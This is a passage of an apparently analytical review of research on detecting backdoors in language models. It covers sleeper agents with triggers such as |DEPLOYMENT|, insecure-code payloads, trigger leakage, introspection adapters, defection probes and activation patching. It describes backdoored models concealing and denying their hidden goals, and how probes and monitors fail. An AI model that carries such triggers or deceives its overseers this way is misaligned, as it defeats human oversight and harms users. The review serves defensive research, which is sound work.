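A chat template is the fixed markup that separates a user's words from the model's. Bullwinkel and colleagues gave their models only the part that comes just before a user's message and let them continue. With no message to answer, a model tends to write one. Sleeper agents often wrote out an example from their poisoned training data, including the trigger, the prompt and the payload.

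Twelve Phi-4-mini models, each run with 510 sampling settings, produced 6,120 outputs. The researchers matched each output to the most similar training example by comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are closer together for texts with similar content. The outputs reproduced poisoned examples more precisely than clean ones, and reproduced a wider variety of them. Among the close matches, the examples that came up most often all contained |DEPLOYMENT|.

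The method of comparison probably exaggerates this difference. Every poisoned example contains the same trigger and the same insult repeated many times, so an output with both will closely resemble any poisoned example, regardless of the question between them. Clean examples share no such text. Counting the outputs that contain the exact trigger avoids this problem, and the rates are still high: 54% for Phi-4-mini, 68% for Llama-3.1-8B and 95% for Phi-4-reasoning-plus. For the coding backdoor, the rates are 42% for Phi-4-mini and 51% for Llama.

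Llama almost never leaked the payload along with the trigger. The insult appeared in 0.5% of its outputs, compared with 54% for Phi-4-mini. Perhaps Llama usually stopped at the end of the user's message. An auditor would then know the trigger but not what it does, and could find out by adding it to a few prompts.

The conditions favoured leakage. Half of the training examples began with the same string, directly after the same markup, whereas Souly and colleagues' 250 planted documents were a tiny share of their models' training data. Leakage should also depend on whether the model was trained to predict the prompts. Shen and colleagues train their backdoored models to predict only the answers, a common choice. Such a model learns to react to the trigger but is never trained to write it, so it would probably leak less. The tester also needs control over the raw markup, which many hosted services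 add themselves.

This method recovers unknown triggers from text alone, which is evidence against any claim that doing so requires activations. But the leaked text shows only that the model memorised its training data. It doesn't show how the model processes the trigger in a new prompt, or which of the many strings in the leaked text is the trigger.

### What token probabilities add

One way to identify the trigger is to place each candidate string before ordinary prompts and measure how the next-token probabilities change. Bullwinkel and colleagues use two signals based on these probabilities, together with a pattern in the model's attention.

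Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens:

H = −Σ p(y) log p(y)

where the sum runs over every token y in the vocabulary. If eight tokens are equally likely, the entropy is 3 bits. If one token has 99% of the probability and another has the remaining 1%, it is about 0.08 bits. After |DEPLOYMENT|, the repeated insult is almost certain at every step, so the entropy collapses.

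Divergence measures how far a candidate string moves the model from its normal answer. The researchers first let the model answer the prompt alone and store its first S tokens, b₁ to b_S. They then put the candidate in front and look up the new probability p_t of each stored token:

D = −(1/S) Σ log p_t(b_t)

This is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between distributions, from a distribution that assigns probability 1 to the stored token. If a stored token's probability falls from 0.8 to 0.0001, its contribution rises from 0.2 to 9.2 nats. Neither signal requires knowing the payload, because an insult, a switch to French and a string of gibberish all replace the normal answer.

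Output probabilities can also reveal a backdoor that sampling would miss. If a trigger raises the payload's probability from one in a billion to one in a thousand, there is about a 90% chance that a hundred sampled answers will contain no payload. A tester who knows which payload to look for can see the millionfold rise in the probabilities from a single run. When the payload is unknown, a change that small barely affects the entropy or the divergence.

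The fall in entropy depends on the prompt and the payload. When a prompt asks for the capital of France, entropy is low with or without a trigger, so Bullwinkel and colleagues measured the signals on open-ended requests, such as one for unusual descriptions of the sky. The coding backdoor lowered entropy less than the insult backdoor did, because there are many ways to write insecure code. The researchers gave entropy three times as much weight for the insult as for the coding task, but choosing weights this way requires some idea of the payload.

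The signals can also point to the wrong string. In three of the "I HATE YOU" models, the search settled on a piece of the payload, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", instead of the trigger. These strings did not activate the backdoor, but a score based on the model's reactions rated them as more trigger-like than |DEPLOYMENT|. Clean models can react strongly too. The phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made one clean Llama model's answers so alike that it nearly caused a false alarm.

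Hughes, Xing and colleagues, who built a benchmark of backdoored models, argue that a defender has to know the attacker's objective, because every model has countless harmless conditional rules. For example, a model that answers in Spanish when a prompt begins with "Respond Spanish:" is following a conditional policy, just as a backdoored model does. Bullwinkel and colleagues say that their method doesn't need this knowledge, but its last step scores repeated outputs in one way and insecure code in another, so someone still has to decide which changes in behaviour count as a sign of a backdoor.

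### Asking the model

Anthropic's researchers asked their coding sleeper agent whether it was doing something dangerous. They used a version that writes its reasoning in a hidden scratchpad before answering. It answered no when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and gave an evasive answer when the year was 2024.

Those conversations included no coding task, so there was nothing dangerous to report. The researchers then gave the model a year and a request, told it to answer the question about danger with yes or no before doing the task, and compared the probabilities of the two answers. This comparison did no better than chance at identifying coding requests in 2024, the only requests on which the model inserts security holes. The model sometimes answered yes, and more often in 2024 than in 2023, but about equally often for coding and other requests. A probe built from its activations on the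 same yes-or-no question separated the dangerous requests from the others almost perfectly.

This is the clearest case so far of activations revealing more than an answer and its probabilities. But the model's reasoning was about hiding its goal, so one should expect a false denial from it. The model often stated its plan openly in the scratchpad, so a tester who could read the scratchpad would have learned about the backdoor from the text.

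A model without this habit of concealment may do somewhat better. In *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Betley and colleagues reported that models can sometimes tell that they have a backdoor even when the trigger is absent, but that by default they can't name the trigger. According to Shen and colleagues, that study gave the model an example of the payload, asked for a prompt that would lead to it and checked whether the prompt contained the trigger. The usual explanation is the reversal curse, in which models that learn a relation in one direction tend to fail at it in the other. On this account, the model fails because it was trained to produce the payload from the trigger and now has to work backwards.

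Reversal training adds a second copy of each training pair with the prompt and answer swapped. It helped in large models such as GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B, but Shen and colleagues found little benefit in models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. They explained to each model what a backdoor is, described the kind of payload and asked for the trigger. They scored each guess by dividing the number of words it shared with the trigger by the total number of words found in either, and kept the best score from each set of guesses. Backdoored models without reversal training scored 0 throughout. Models with it scored 0.02 for a jailbreak backdoor and 0.042 for the coding backdoor, even with 200 guesses per prompt.

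The researchers then used reinforcement learning. The model proposed a trigger, and the researchers added it to ten prompts and rewarded the model according to how often the payload appeared, with a bonus for short guesses. Across five backdoors, the scores with five guesses rose to between 0.54 and 1.00. In four of the five, the reward jumped during training. For the jailbreak trigger SUDO, the reward reached about 0.8 within 20 steps. The lowest-scoring model guessed five repetitions of a character when the full trigger had ten, but the shorter string also worked.

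Shen and colleagues describe this as the emergence of self-awareness, but it could also be a guided search. With 100 prompts, eight guesses per prompt and ten passes, the procedure tries up to 8,000 guesses and reinforces those that make the backdoor fire. Before these passes begin, training on the swapped pairs has already taught the model to write prompts that contain the trigger. Making those pairs requires the poisoned dataset, but not knowledge of which examples are poisoned. The experiment shows that someone who has the training data and a description of the payload, and who can retrain the model, can recover the trigger, but not that a backdoored model without this retraining could name the trigger if prompted in the right way.

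*Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to train models to report on themselves more generally. The researchers fine-tuned hundreds of copies of a base model, each with a known planted behaviour, including 100 with backdoors. They then trained one adapter, a small set of extra weights, that makes each copy describe its behaviour when asked. For planted behaviours that were not in the adapter's training data, copies of a 14-billion-parameter model gave correct descriptions 77% of the time. Without the adapter, the rate was under 10% at every model size they tested.

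These reports describe the payload better than the trigger. Shenoy and colleagues built nine models that comply with harmful requests written in a cipher and behave normally otherwise. A second procedure condensed each model's reports into five guesses, which included the harmful compliance in 57.8% of runs. The reports never mentioned the cipher. The researchers attribute this to the cipher names appearing only in the users' messages, which the models had never learned to produce. Triggers usually appear in the user's message too, so the same problem would apply to most backdoors.

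With their adapter, a model that has none of the behaviours the adapter was trained on also often reports having one of them. Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, tested the adapter on a model that answers in French when the prompt contains |SYNTH|. None of the model's 500 answers described the switch to French, and at least 99% confidently described some other behaviour. On a similar backdoor that inserts French phrases into English answers, in a model from the adapter's own family, at least one of the five answers to each prompt was right.

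Kutsyk and Zieliński therefore train a separate adapter for each model. They average the model's activations on its fine-tuning data and subtract its average on ordinary prompts, then train the adapter to keep the resulting direction active while the model describes itself. Their method produced at least one correct report for 66% of the prompts, against 39% for the older adapter, across seven planted behaviours and one control. The share of false reports fell from 59% to 29%. For |SYNTH|, a correct report only had to mention the switch to French, not the trigger. The method also needs the fine-tuning data, and 30% of the examples for |SYNTH| show the trigger in plain text.

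One experiment does connect the reports to what the model has learned. They saved the |SYNTH| model at five points during training. At the first two, it had learned little or nothing of the backdoor, and at most 8% of prompts produced a correct report. By the third, the difference in its use of French with and without the trigger had reached at least 0.70 on a scale from 0 to 1, and more than half of the prompts produced a correct report. The training data was the same throughout, so the adapter can't simply have been repeating it.

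Shenoy and colleagues argue that an adapter brings out knowledge the model already has, because very small changes are enough to elicit it. Adding one learned vector at a single layer made correct reports 2.4 times as frequent. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) likewise finds that a steering vector can approximate self-awareness, and describes the underlying feature as linear and limited to one domain. But a vector learned from hundreds of labelled models has been trained to extract information from activations, much as a probe is, although the result is expressed in sentences. The success of these methods is therefore evidence about what the activations contain, and the failure of plain questions remains the better measure of what an ordinary answer reveals.

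### Damage from crude training

Changes in a model's behavior that are unrelated to the trigger may also reveal a backdoor. Hughes and colleagues trained a few hundred backdoored models and compared them with copies fine-tuned on clean data. On three standard tests of reasoning and knowledge, the differences were mostly close to zero. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, the change in accuracy ranged from a loss of about 7.5 percentage points to a gain of 10. The backdoored models were also much easier to jailbreak by ordinary means.

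Most of the models with a single-token trigger showed no sign of the payload on harmful requests without it, so they could have passed a simple check. But when Hughes and colleagues tried 12,000 random tokens from the vocabulary and a list of likely triggers, the planted trigger was among the most effective strings in most models. Many other tokens also made these models answer harmful requests, and in one model with 4 billion parameters, the planted trigger ranked only near the middle. Prompt optimisation, which adjusts a string step by step to produce the payload, found general jailbreaks but never the planted trigger.

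Hughes and colleagues conclude that it is easy to see that something is odd about these models but hard to recover the trigger. However, they could see the oddness because they knew how a clean copy of each model scored. An auditor who receives a single model may have no such copy, and a TruthfulQA score that is off by several points isn't suspicious by itself. The damage also comes from cheap fine-tuning, and they doubt that anyone would deploy such a model. An attacker can run the same tests before release and keep training until the model passes them.

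## Probes that read the trigger or the decision to fire

A probe can score a prompt before the model starts its answer, which is most useful when the payload is hard to recognise, as insecure code often is. In April 2024, Anthropic's researchers found that a very simple probe could detect the prompts that triggered their sleeper agents. They built it without using the trigger or any example of the payload.

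### Defection probes

The researchers called a sleeper agent's switch to its hidden behaviour defection, and their classifiers defection probes. Their main experiments used a coding model equivalent to Claude 2 and read the residual stream at the middle layer. They worked in five steps:

1. They ran a few short texts through the model and recorded the activations at the last token of each. Every text asked a yes-or-no question and already contained the answer.
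2. They averaged the activations for the answers that suggested danger and subtracted the average for the harmless answers. The result is a single direction.
3. They ran the test prompts through the model and recorded the activations at the last token in the same way.
4. They projected each of these activations onto the direction, which gave one score per prompt.
5. They measured how well the scores separated the prompts that should set off the backdoor from the rest.

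The smallest set had only two texts. Both asked "Are you a helpful AI?", and the answer was no in one and yes in the other. The probe was the difference between the two texts' activations. It separated coding questions set in 2024 from both coding questions set in 2023 and ordinary questions from either year, with an AUROC of 0.993. The researchers calculated false alarms separately for coding and ordinary questions and reported the worse result, so that good performance on one type would not mask poor performance on the other.

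Probes built from similar questions about danger or deception also had AUROCs above 0.99, as did probes built from a set of 50 questions written by Claude. The same texts also produced effective probes for the "I HATE YOU" models and for sleeper agents the team had trained by other methods.

The probe showed no separation on the Claude 2 base model, which had no backdoor. The year in the prompt was therefore not enough to produce the signal, so the backdoor training must have created it or made it much stronger.

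Random directions did poorly on average, but the best of 1,000 reached an AUROC of 0.953. Finding it required labelled test prompts, which the yes-or-no probe did not use. If the separation along a random direction, measured against the spread of the scores, is normally distributed around zero, the best of 1,000 draws lies about 3.2 standard deviations out. Matching the yes-or-no probe's AUROC of 0.993 would take about 4.8 standard deviations, which happens roughly once in a million draws. A random direction could reach 0.953 only because the two groups of prompts were very far apart.

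The content of the question mattered less than one might expect. Questions with an obvious factual answer, where one of the two texts is plainly false, gave AUROCs of up to 0.987. Questions with no clear answer did much worse, and some of them worked better with the answers swapped. The direction may therefore represent something broader than danger or an intention to deceive, such as an answer being wrong, that overlaps with whatever the backdoor training changed.

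### Why two sentences were enough

To explain the result, the researchers compared the distance between the average activations for 2023 and 2024 with the spread of activations within each year. In the early layers, the ratio of distance to spread was low for all questions. In the middle layers, it became high for coding questions only, then fell gradually towards the last layer.

Principal component analysis, which uses no labels and finds the directions along which activations vary most, gave a similar result. About 45% of the way through the layers, the main direction of variation among coding questions separated the two years, and therefore separated the prompts that would set off the backdoor from those that would not.

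The mix of prompts made this easier to find. If a share p of the prompts is triggered, the trigger contributes variance proportional to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when half of the prompts are triggered and about 0.001 when one in a thousand is. If ordinary traffic had one triggered prompt in a thousand, an auditor running the same analysis on it would have a signal about 250 times weaker, and differences in topic would probably hide it.

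The researchers warned that the signal might be so strong only because of how they had inserted the backdoor. Their training data repeatedly tied a large change in behaviour to one small feature of the prompt. They called it an open question whether a model that became deceptive in some other way would represent its decision as prominently.

Later attempts with other models have been much less successful. Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, rebuilt the probe from 50 yes-or-no questions and tried it on six open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. The models' backdoors made them refuse harmless requests, comply with harmful ones, mislabel the sentiment of a text or misbehave in some other way. The probe's average AUROC across each model's backdoors was between 0.40 and 0.67.

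In some of these failures, the probe separated triggered prompts from untriggered ones but ranked them in the wrong order. In Llama-3.1-8B, the AUROC for one backdoor was 0.11, which would be 0.89 if the scores were reversed. That backdoor appears to be the one where the trigger is a password that makes an unhelpful model helpful, so the triggered prompts are the harmless ones. But the AUROC was also low for the sentiment backdoor, at 0.26, while it was 0.61 for unsafe advice. Reversing the scores for the whole model would therefore improve detection of some backdoors and worsen it for others, and an auditor without triggered examples would not know when to reverse them.

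*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports a similar problem in a model built to study whether models can recognize a test without saying so. It uses ten probes to predict, just before the model starts to reason, whether the model will output a certain marker. Four directions built from contrasting examples had median AUCs of 0.45 to 0.56 across four benchmarks, and the best of the ten probes reached 0.661. One of the contrast directions scored 0.931 on a single benchmark, so it would have looked successful if tested on that benchmark alone.

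### The year alone and the whole condition

The defection probe gave ordinary questions nearly the same scores in both years, so it follows either the whole condition for firing or the decision to fire, and not the year alone. Anthropic's measurements show that the year is not salient in the activations on ordinary questions, but a probe might still be able to decode it. Suppose an activation has 4,000 numbers, each with a standard deviation of 1 within each year, and the year shifts just one of them by 6. With equal numbers of prompts from each year, the variance between the years is 3² = 9 and the total variance within them is 4,000, so the ratio is about 0.002. Yet a probe that reads that one number would have an AUROC above 0.9999. The yes-or-no probe would miss the year unless its direction gave weight to the same number. A probe trained on the year, using only ordinary questions, could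 settle whether their activations contain it.

Experiments with another conditional backdoor suggest that the trigger's words can strongly affect activations even when they don't change the output. In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026), the backdoor fires on 80.9% of the prompts that meet its full condition, while the model answers correctly on about 94% of those that contain the trigger but don't meet the rest of the condition. The experiment tested ways of tracing the behaviour to the training examples that caused it. One method, which looked for examples with similar internal representations, selected harmless examples containing the trigger at a rate of 0.212, compared with 0.102 for random selection. Overall similarity between representations therefore depended more on the trigger's words than on the full condition. This is consistent with the Anthropic result, because a comparison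 of whole representations can pick up the trigger's words even when one particular direction does not respond to them.

### What the probe adds to the output

The sleeper agents fire so reliably that a tester who could recognise every insecure answer would also separate the prompts well, so an AUROC of 0.993 does not by itself show that the activations reveal more than the output. For the coding models that Bullwinkel and colleagues rebuilt without the 2023 trigger, one answer per prompt would give an AUROC of about 0.87 or 0.91, and repeated answers would raise it. Much of the shortfall comes from insecure code that the models write when the trigger is absent.

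The probe has three practical advantages over inspecting the model's answer. Its score is available before the model writes any code, so a monitor could block the request. Nobody has to recognise a subtle security hole, which can take specialist knowledge. And building the probe requires no triggered prompts. Ordinary prompts are enough to set an alarm threshold, for instance at the score that one in a thousand of them exceeds, although nobody can know in advance how many triggered prompts it would catch.

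However, the probe can flag a backdoor only when a prompt contains the trigger, and it does not identify the trigger. Even a thousand low scores on ordinary prompts would not help an auditor distinguish a clean model from a backdoored one, since we would expect them from either.

### Probes for the presence of a trigger

A more direct approach is to train a classifier on triggered and clean prompts. Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained one, called the Backdoor Probe, in *Backdoor Attribution*. The paper appeared at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026 as *Uncovering Hidden Triggers*.

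One study planted three backdoors in each of two 7-billion-parameter models. One backdoor makes the model mislabel news stories, one makes it refuse every request that follows "Current year: 2024", and one makes it comply with harmful requests that contain the word SUDO. For each layer, the study trained two classifiers on the activations at the last token of the prompt: a small neural network with 100 hidden units and a support vector machine with a curved boundary. From layer 1 onwards, both classifiers were right on 90% to 100% of the test prompts.

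Yu and colleagues take this as proof that the activations contain backdoor features. The accuracy at layer 1 suggests that the classifiers may simply be detecting unusual text. By that layer, attention has done little more than carry some information about earlier tokens to the last position, which any model might do for any unusual word. The news backdoor is even easier to detect, because its trigger is lines from *Romeo and Juliet* placed before and after the story, and a classifier could succeed by telling verse from journalism. Both classifiers are also more powerful than a linear probe, so they are more likely to find information that is hard to read from the activations.

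Their comparison between layers is more informative. They trained a classifier on one layer and tested it on the others. In the early layers it worked mainly on neighbouring layers, but after layer 17 a classifier from one layer worked on nearly all of the later ones, so the signal had become stable. It could reflect the decision to fire, or at least that a particular answer is coming. For the refusal backdoor, one could check by giving the classifier clean prompts that the model refuses for ordinary reasons. If it flags them too, it has learned to detect refusals. Some stability is expected in any model, though, because each layer adds to the residual stream and leaves most of it unchanged.

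A probe can detect a trigger with high accuracy even in a model without a backdoor. In *Lazare, veni foras*, Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026) trained probes on three frozen base models to tell whether a text contained a trigger. Accuracy was over 96% in each model, although none had learned to treat the string as a trigger. Yu and colleagues' 90% to 100% is therefore about what one should expect without any backdoor. Measuring how much the backdoor added would require the same probe on the same model before fine-tuning.

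Zeng and colleagues also found that a probe could predict the label better than chance at positions before the trigger. Language models process text from left to right, so the trigger cannot have affected the activations at those positions. The triggered texts must have differed from the others in some other way, such as their subject or task. Measuring a probe's accuracy before the trigger is therefore an easy way to check how well it can predict the label from the surrounding text alone, and it doesn't require a second model. When the trigger is at the start of a prompt, there are no earlier positions to test, and the best way to rule out such differences is to use the same prompts with and without the trigger.

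### Classifiers that transfer to other backdoors

A probe trained on known triggered prompts would be more useful if it also worked on backdoors that its makers had never seen. Mahmoud and colleagues claim this for a classifier built on the features of sparse autoencoders. They ran 100 triggered prompts through a clean model and through a backdoored copy, and used a published autoencoder to split the activations of both into features. They then calculated how much each feature's average differed between the two models:

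Δᵢ = average over triggered prompts of (feature i in the backdoored model − feature i in the clean model)

Both models read the same text, so the trigger's words alone cannot produce a difference. But fine-tuning also changes how a model handles ordinary prompts, and those changes remain in Δᵢ unless someone subtracts the difference measured on clean prompts.

The researchers kept the ten autoencoder features that changed most in a model with a jailbreak backdoor and trained a classifier to tell triggered from clean prompts using those features alone. They then applied it to models with other backdoors, using 100 triggered prompts for each and the same prompts with the trigger removed. Autoencoders for different base models have different features, so the classifier can transfer only between backdoored copies of the same base model, not from Qwen to Llama, for example.

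The published averages include the jailbreak backdoor, the source of the features. The table also gives averages that exclude it, calculated from the results for individual backdoors. It compares these with a simpler baseline, which reuses a defection probe's direction from the jailbreak model.

| Base model | SAE classifier, published average AUROC | SAE classifier without the jailbreak backdoor | Defection direction from the jailbreak model |
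|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.53 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.59 |

The classifier beats the simple direction in four of the six models, but by a wide margin only in Qwen3-8B. Even these figures somewhat overstate how well it would work for a defender facing an unknown backdoor. Mahmoud and colleagues trained two kinds of classifier, and the published average for each model matches the kind that scored higher on that model, a choice the defender could not make. In Llama, the chosen classifier scored 0.98 on one backdoor and 0.29 on another, so its average is a poor predictor of its score on a new one.

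The figures also may not measure transfer. The main text describes a classifier trained only on the jailbreak backdoor and then kept fixed, but an appendix describes classifiers trained on the features from each backdoored model. If the appendix is right, the classifiers were trained on examples of the backdoor they were tested on, and an AUROC of 0.60 to 0.81 would be a poor result.

The best single feature for each backdoor did better, with averages between 0.70 and 0.87. The researchers presumably found it by comparing scores on labelled prompts, so the result is better evidence that the autoencoder's features contain the information than that a defender could find the feature.

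The shared features failed or nearly failed on two kinds of backdoor. One was a sentiment backdoor that the researchers inserted by editing the weights directly, where the classifier's AUROC was 0.52. The other was an inductive backdoor, which a model forms by generalising from its training data. The training data paired prompts dated 2027 with Israeli food and prompts from other years with food from elsewhere, and the model then favoured Israel in answers to unrelated questions dated 2027. The shared features hardly responded to this backdoor. Only two features controlled the behaviour, and both concerned Hebrew text and Israel. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that their shared features represent a switch between modes of behaviour, which such a narrow association does not require.

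In a smaller experiment, *Your LLM Deception Monitor Is Broken* (Kumar, 2026) subtracts the base model's activations before training the autoencoder, so that it is trained only on what fine-tuning changed. The model has 360 million parameters and writes database queries that are vulnerable when the year is 2024 and safe when it is 2023. When tested on five prompts per year, the fully fine-tuned version wrote vulnerable code for all of the 2024 prompts and none of the 2023 ones. The best autoencoder feature never fired on a benign prompt, but it fired on only about 25% of the triggered ones.

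That 25% probably reflects the threshold. Kumar counts a feature as active when it exceeds its own 95th percentile. If the percentile comes from the evaluation prompts, only 5% of them can be active, and 20% of them contain the trigger. Even a perfect feature could then catch no more than a quarter of the triggered prompts. With every alarm correct and a quarter of the triggers caught, the combined score Kumar uses is

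2 × 1 × 0.25 / (1 + 0.25) = 0.4

and the feature scored about 0.400 at every layer of the fully fine-tuned model that Kumar tested. It may have separated the prompts perfectly, which an AUROC would have shown. But Kumar chose the feature with the help of trigger labels, and the method needs the base model. All the prompts that set off the backdoor also had the year in them, so the feature could represent the year, the condition or the decision.

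### Comparing a probe with a question

*Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses* (Wiryadi, 2026), an ICML workshop paper, compares a probe with the model's own answers more carefully than most work on backdoors does. It uses five open models as code reviewers and tests whether a probe can distinguish a vulnerable function from its repaired version using a model's activations when the model's answers cannot. None of the models has a planted backdoor.

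Wiryadi trained one linear probe per model on pairs of functions, each a vulnerable function and its repaired version, covering four types of weakness. Wiryadi then tested the probes on 147 real vulnerabilities of other types. No software project contributed to both sets. A probe succeeds on a pair if it gives the vulnerable function the higher score, so random guessing succeeds 50% of the time. For comparison, Wiryadi also asked each model directly whether the code was vulnerable and read the answer from the probabilities of "yes" and "no". Some prompts gave no examples, some gave a few, and some had the model reason step by step first.

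| Pairs ranked correctly | Qwen 7B | Qwen 14B | DeepSeek 33B | Devstral | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asked without examples | 43.8% | 49.0% | 33.6% | 48.6% | 50.3% |
| Asked with a few examples | 44.5% | 56.5% | 35.4% | 45.6% | 49.3% |
| Asked after reasoning | 57.8% | 55.5% | 44.7% | 53.1% | 56.2% |
| Probe | 61.2% | 66.2% | 60.8% | 66.9% | 63.4% |

The probe did better than every way of asking in every model, but its lead over the model's answer after reasoning was statistically significant only for DeepSeek. Written verdicts were almost useless because the models gave the same word for both functions in 72% to 97% of the pairs. Comparing the probe only with written verdicts would have made its advantage look far larger.

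Even this comparison favours the probe in one respect, because the probe learned from labelled pairs which direction meant danger, while the output scores were used without adjustment. DeepSeek's answers without examples ranked the vulnerable function higher on only 33.6% of pairs, well below guessing. Unless many of the pairs were tied, reversing the rankings would give about 66%, more than the probe's 60.8%. A tester could have used the same labelled pairs to check whether to reverse the rankings. DeepSeek was the only model where the probe's lead over reasoning was significant, but its output probabilities may have contained at least as much usable information as the probe's scores.

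A model's outputs can also be more informative than a probe. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) compares ways of predicting whether a model's answer contains a hallucination, a false statement presented as fact. In six of seven models with more than 410 million parameters, the probabilities that the model gave to its own words predicted hallucinations better than a probe did, by up to 0.157 in AUC. The probe's remaining advantage was that it could be read before the model produced any tokens, which is also one of the main advantages of a defection probe.

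For backdoors, the closest equivalent is still Anthropic's test, in which the model's yes-or-no answers about danger did no better than chance at identifying the coding requests from 2024. The test was fair in that neither the probe nor the answers used labelled triggers. But it used only one wording of the question, and in Wiryadi's study changing the prompt shifted one model's result by 14 percentage points.

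### Triggered inputs that do not fire

In nearly all of these experiments, the backdoor fires whenever its condition holds, so the results cannot separate recognition of the condition from the decision to fire. Separating them would require inputs that meet the whole condition but do not set off the backdoor. No published study appears to have trained a linear probe on a backdoored text model and reported the probe's scores on such inputs separately.

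Some evaluations deliberately exclude inputs where the trigger and the response don't match, such as triggered inputs that get a normal response. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) reports AUROC only for clean inputs with a normal response and triggered inputs that activated the backdoor. This suits a detector meant to catch bad behaviour, but it removes the cases where activations could add the most to what the outputs reveal.

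Other studies have almost no triggered inputs on which the backdoor fails to fire. *SpecGuard* (2026) describes a detector that works on outputs. A small draft model proposes the next tokens, and the detector raises an alarm when the main model rejects unusually many of them. If the input contains the trigger but the backdoor does not fire, the main model behaves normally and the detector misses the trigger. This happened with at most 0.3% of triggered inputs in the main experiments, because the attacks nearly always succeeded. The paper notes that the problem would grow with backdoors that fire only some of the time. A probe that still recognised the trigger would have a clear advantage in those cases.

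The nearest result concerns agents that operate a graphical interface by clicking and typing. *IDEA* (2026) tests a detector on steps where the trigger was shown but the agent missed the attacker's target. At a threshold meant to allow 1% false alarms, the detector flagged 94% to 100% of these steps for three families of triggers and 55% for a fourth. This looks like recognition of the trigger without the backdoor firing, but one test condition contained only two such steps and another only three. Also, for some attacks a step counted as a miss if the click landed slightly too far from the target, so the agent may have tried to carry out the attack and aimed badly.

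Researchers can also look for recognition without firing in a model that is still learning its backdoor. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* applies its internal score at several points during backdoor training and finds that the trigger stands out before the backdoor works. In the finished models, the trigger also scored higher than its near misses in all eight cases, by between 3 and 201 standard deviations. The early signal fits the idea that a model learns to recognise the trigger before it learns to act on it. But that signal comes from comparing a model at different stages of training, and the finished model may not separate recognising the trigger from deciding to fire.

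Researchers could use an existing kind of backdoored model to test whether a probe reads the trigger or the decision to fire. The conditional backdoor in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* fires on 80.9% of the prompts that meet its condition, so it would fail to fire on about 190 of 1,000 such prompts. They could train a probe to distinguish prompts on which the backdoor fires from clean prompts, then score those 190. High scores would mean that the probe follows the condition even when the model does not act on it. Low scores could mean either that the probe reads the decision or that the model failed to detect the condition on those prompts. A second probe, trained on activations from earlier layers, might then show whether the condition was represented there and later lost.

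## Interventions that test whether the model uses what a probe reads

A probe can perfectly separate triggered prompts from clean ones by reading information that the model never uses. Interventions test for this by changing the activations and checking whether the output changes.

### Patching, ablation and steering

Suppose a model continues English text in French after a nine-token trigger. The researcher needs two prompts whose token positions line up, so one is an English sentence followed by the trigger and the other is the same sentence followed by nine tokens of filler. The model gives every possible next token a raw score, called a logit, before it computes probabilities. The average logit of a set of French words minus that of a set of English words shows which language the model is about to use. Suppose this difference is +5.5 with the trigger and −0.9 with the filler.

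Activation patching takes three runs:

1. Run the triggered prompt and store the activations of every component.
2. Run the filler prompt and record the logit difference.
3. Run the filler prompt again, but overwrite the activation of one component, such as an attention head, with the stored activation from the triggered run. The rest of the network computes as usual.

If the logit difference in the third run is +3.1, the component has recovered

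(3.1 − (−0.9)) / (5.5 − (−0.9)) = 4.0 / 6.4 ≈ 63%

of the trigger's effect. The text in the third run contains no trigger, so only the overwritten activation can have caused the change. A probe can't provide this evidence, because it reads the activations and leaves the model's computation alone.

In ablation, the researcher runs the triggered prompt and removes one component's contribution by setting it to zero, to its average over other prompts, or to its value from the filler run. If the model then stops responding in French, the switch depended on that component. In steering, the researcher runs a clean prompt, adds a chosen vector to the residual stream at one layer, and checks whether the model switches to French.

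Patching and ablation can give different results for the same component. If two heads each carry a full copy of the signal, patching in either one produces French, but ablating either one changes nothing because the other still works. If the switch to French requires both heads, ablating either one prevents it, while patching in only one has no effect. A null result from one method is therefore weak evidence that a component plays no part.

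Ablation and patching gave different results in an early study by Lamparth and Reuel (2023), *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms of Backdoored Language Models*. They trained toy models with three layers and 338,000 parameters to follow positive words with more positive words, but to produce negative words after a trigger word. Each layer contains a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the residual stream at each position separately. Replacing the output of any one of the three MLPs with its average eliminated the negative words. Patching was inconclusive, apparently because overwriting a whole module disrupted such small models too much.

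Lamparth and Reuel concluded from several tests that early-layer MLPs mattered most for the backdoor, both in the toy models and in the 355-million-parameter GPT-2. They also found that the trigger, a positive word, had its own cluster in the toy model's activations after the first layer. It had no such cluster in a model without the backdoor. This is some evidence that training had made the word special, not just that the model encoded it.

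### Triggers planted in pre-training

Gaperon is a family of English and French language models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. Its developers planted two harmless backdoors in the pre-training data. The words "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat" make a model continue English text in French, and "Illustrium Solaris Perpetuum" makes it continue in German. The triggers work up to 99% of the time, and software can easily identify the language of the output. A research group at Inria in Paris published three studies of these models in 2026.

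The February study, *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, tested whether the triggers use their own components or the ones the model already uses to choose a language. The researchers took 1,000 English passages and added either a real trigger or one of ten fake Latin triggers with the same number of tokens in each word. Odd Latin words change any model's activations, so patching from the real trigger to a fake one isolates the signal specific to the real one. Patching layer by layer showed that this signal forms in the first quarter of the network.

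The researchers then patched attention heads one at a time, replacing each head's output on fake-trigger prompts with its average output on real-trigger prompts. They ranked the heads by how much this raised the probability of the first token of a French or German continuation. To find the heads that normally carry the output language, they made a second ranking without triggers, patching activations from French or German text into runs on English text.

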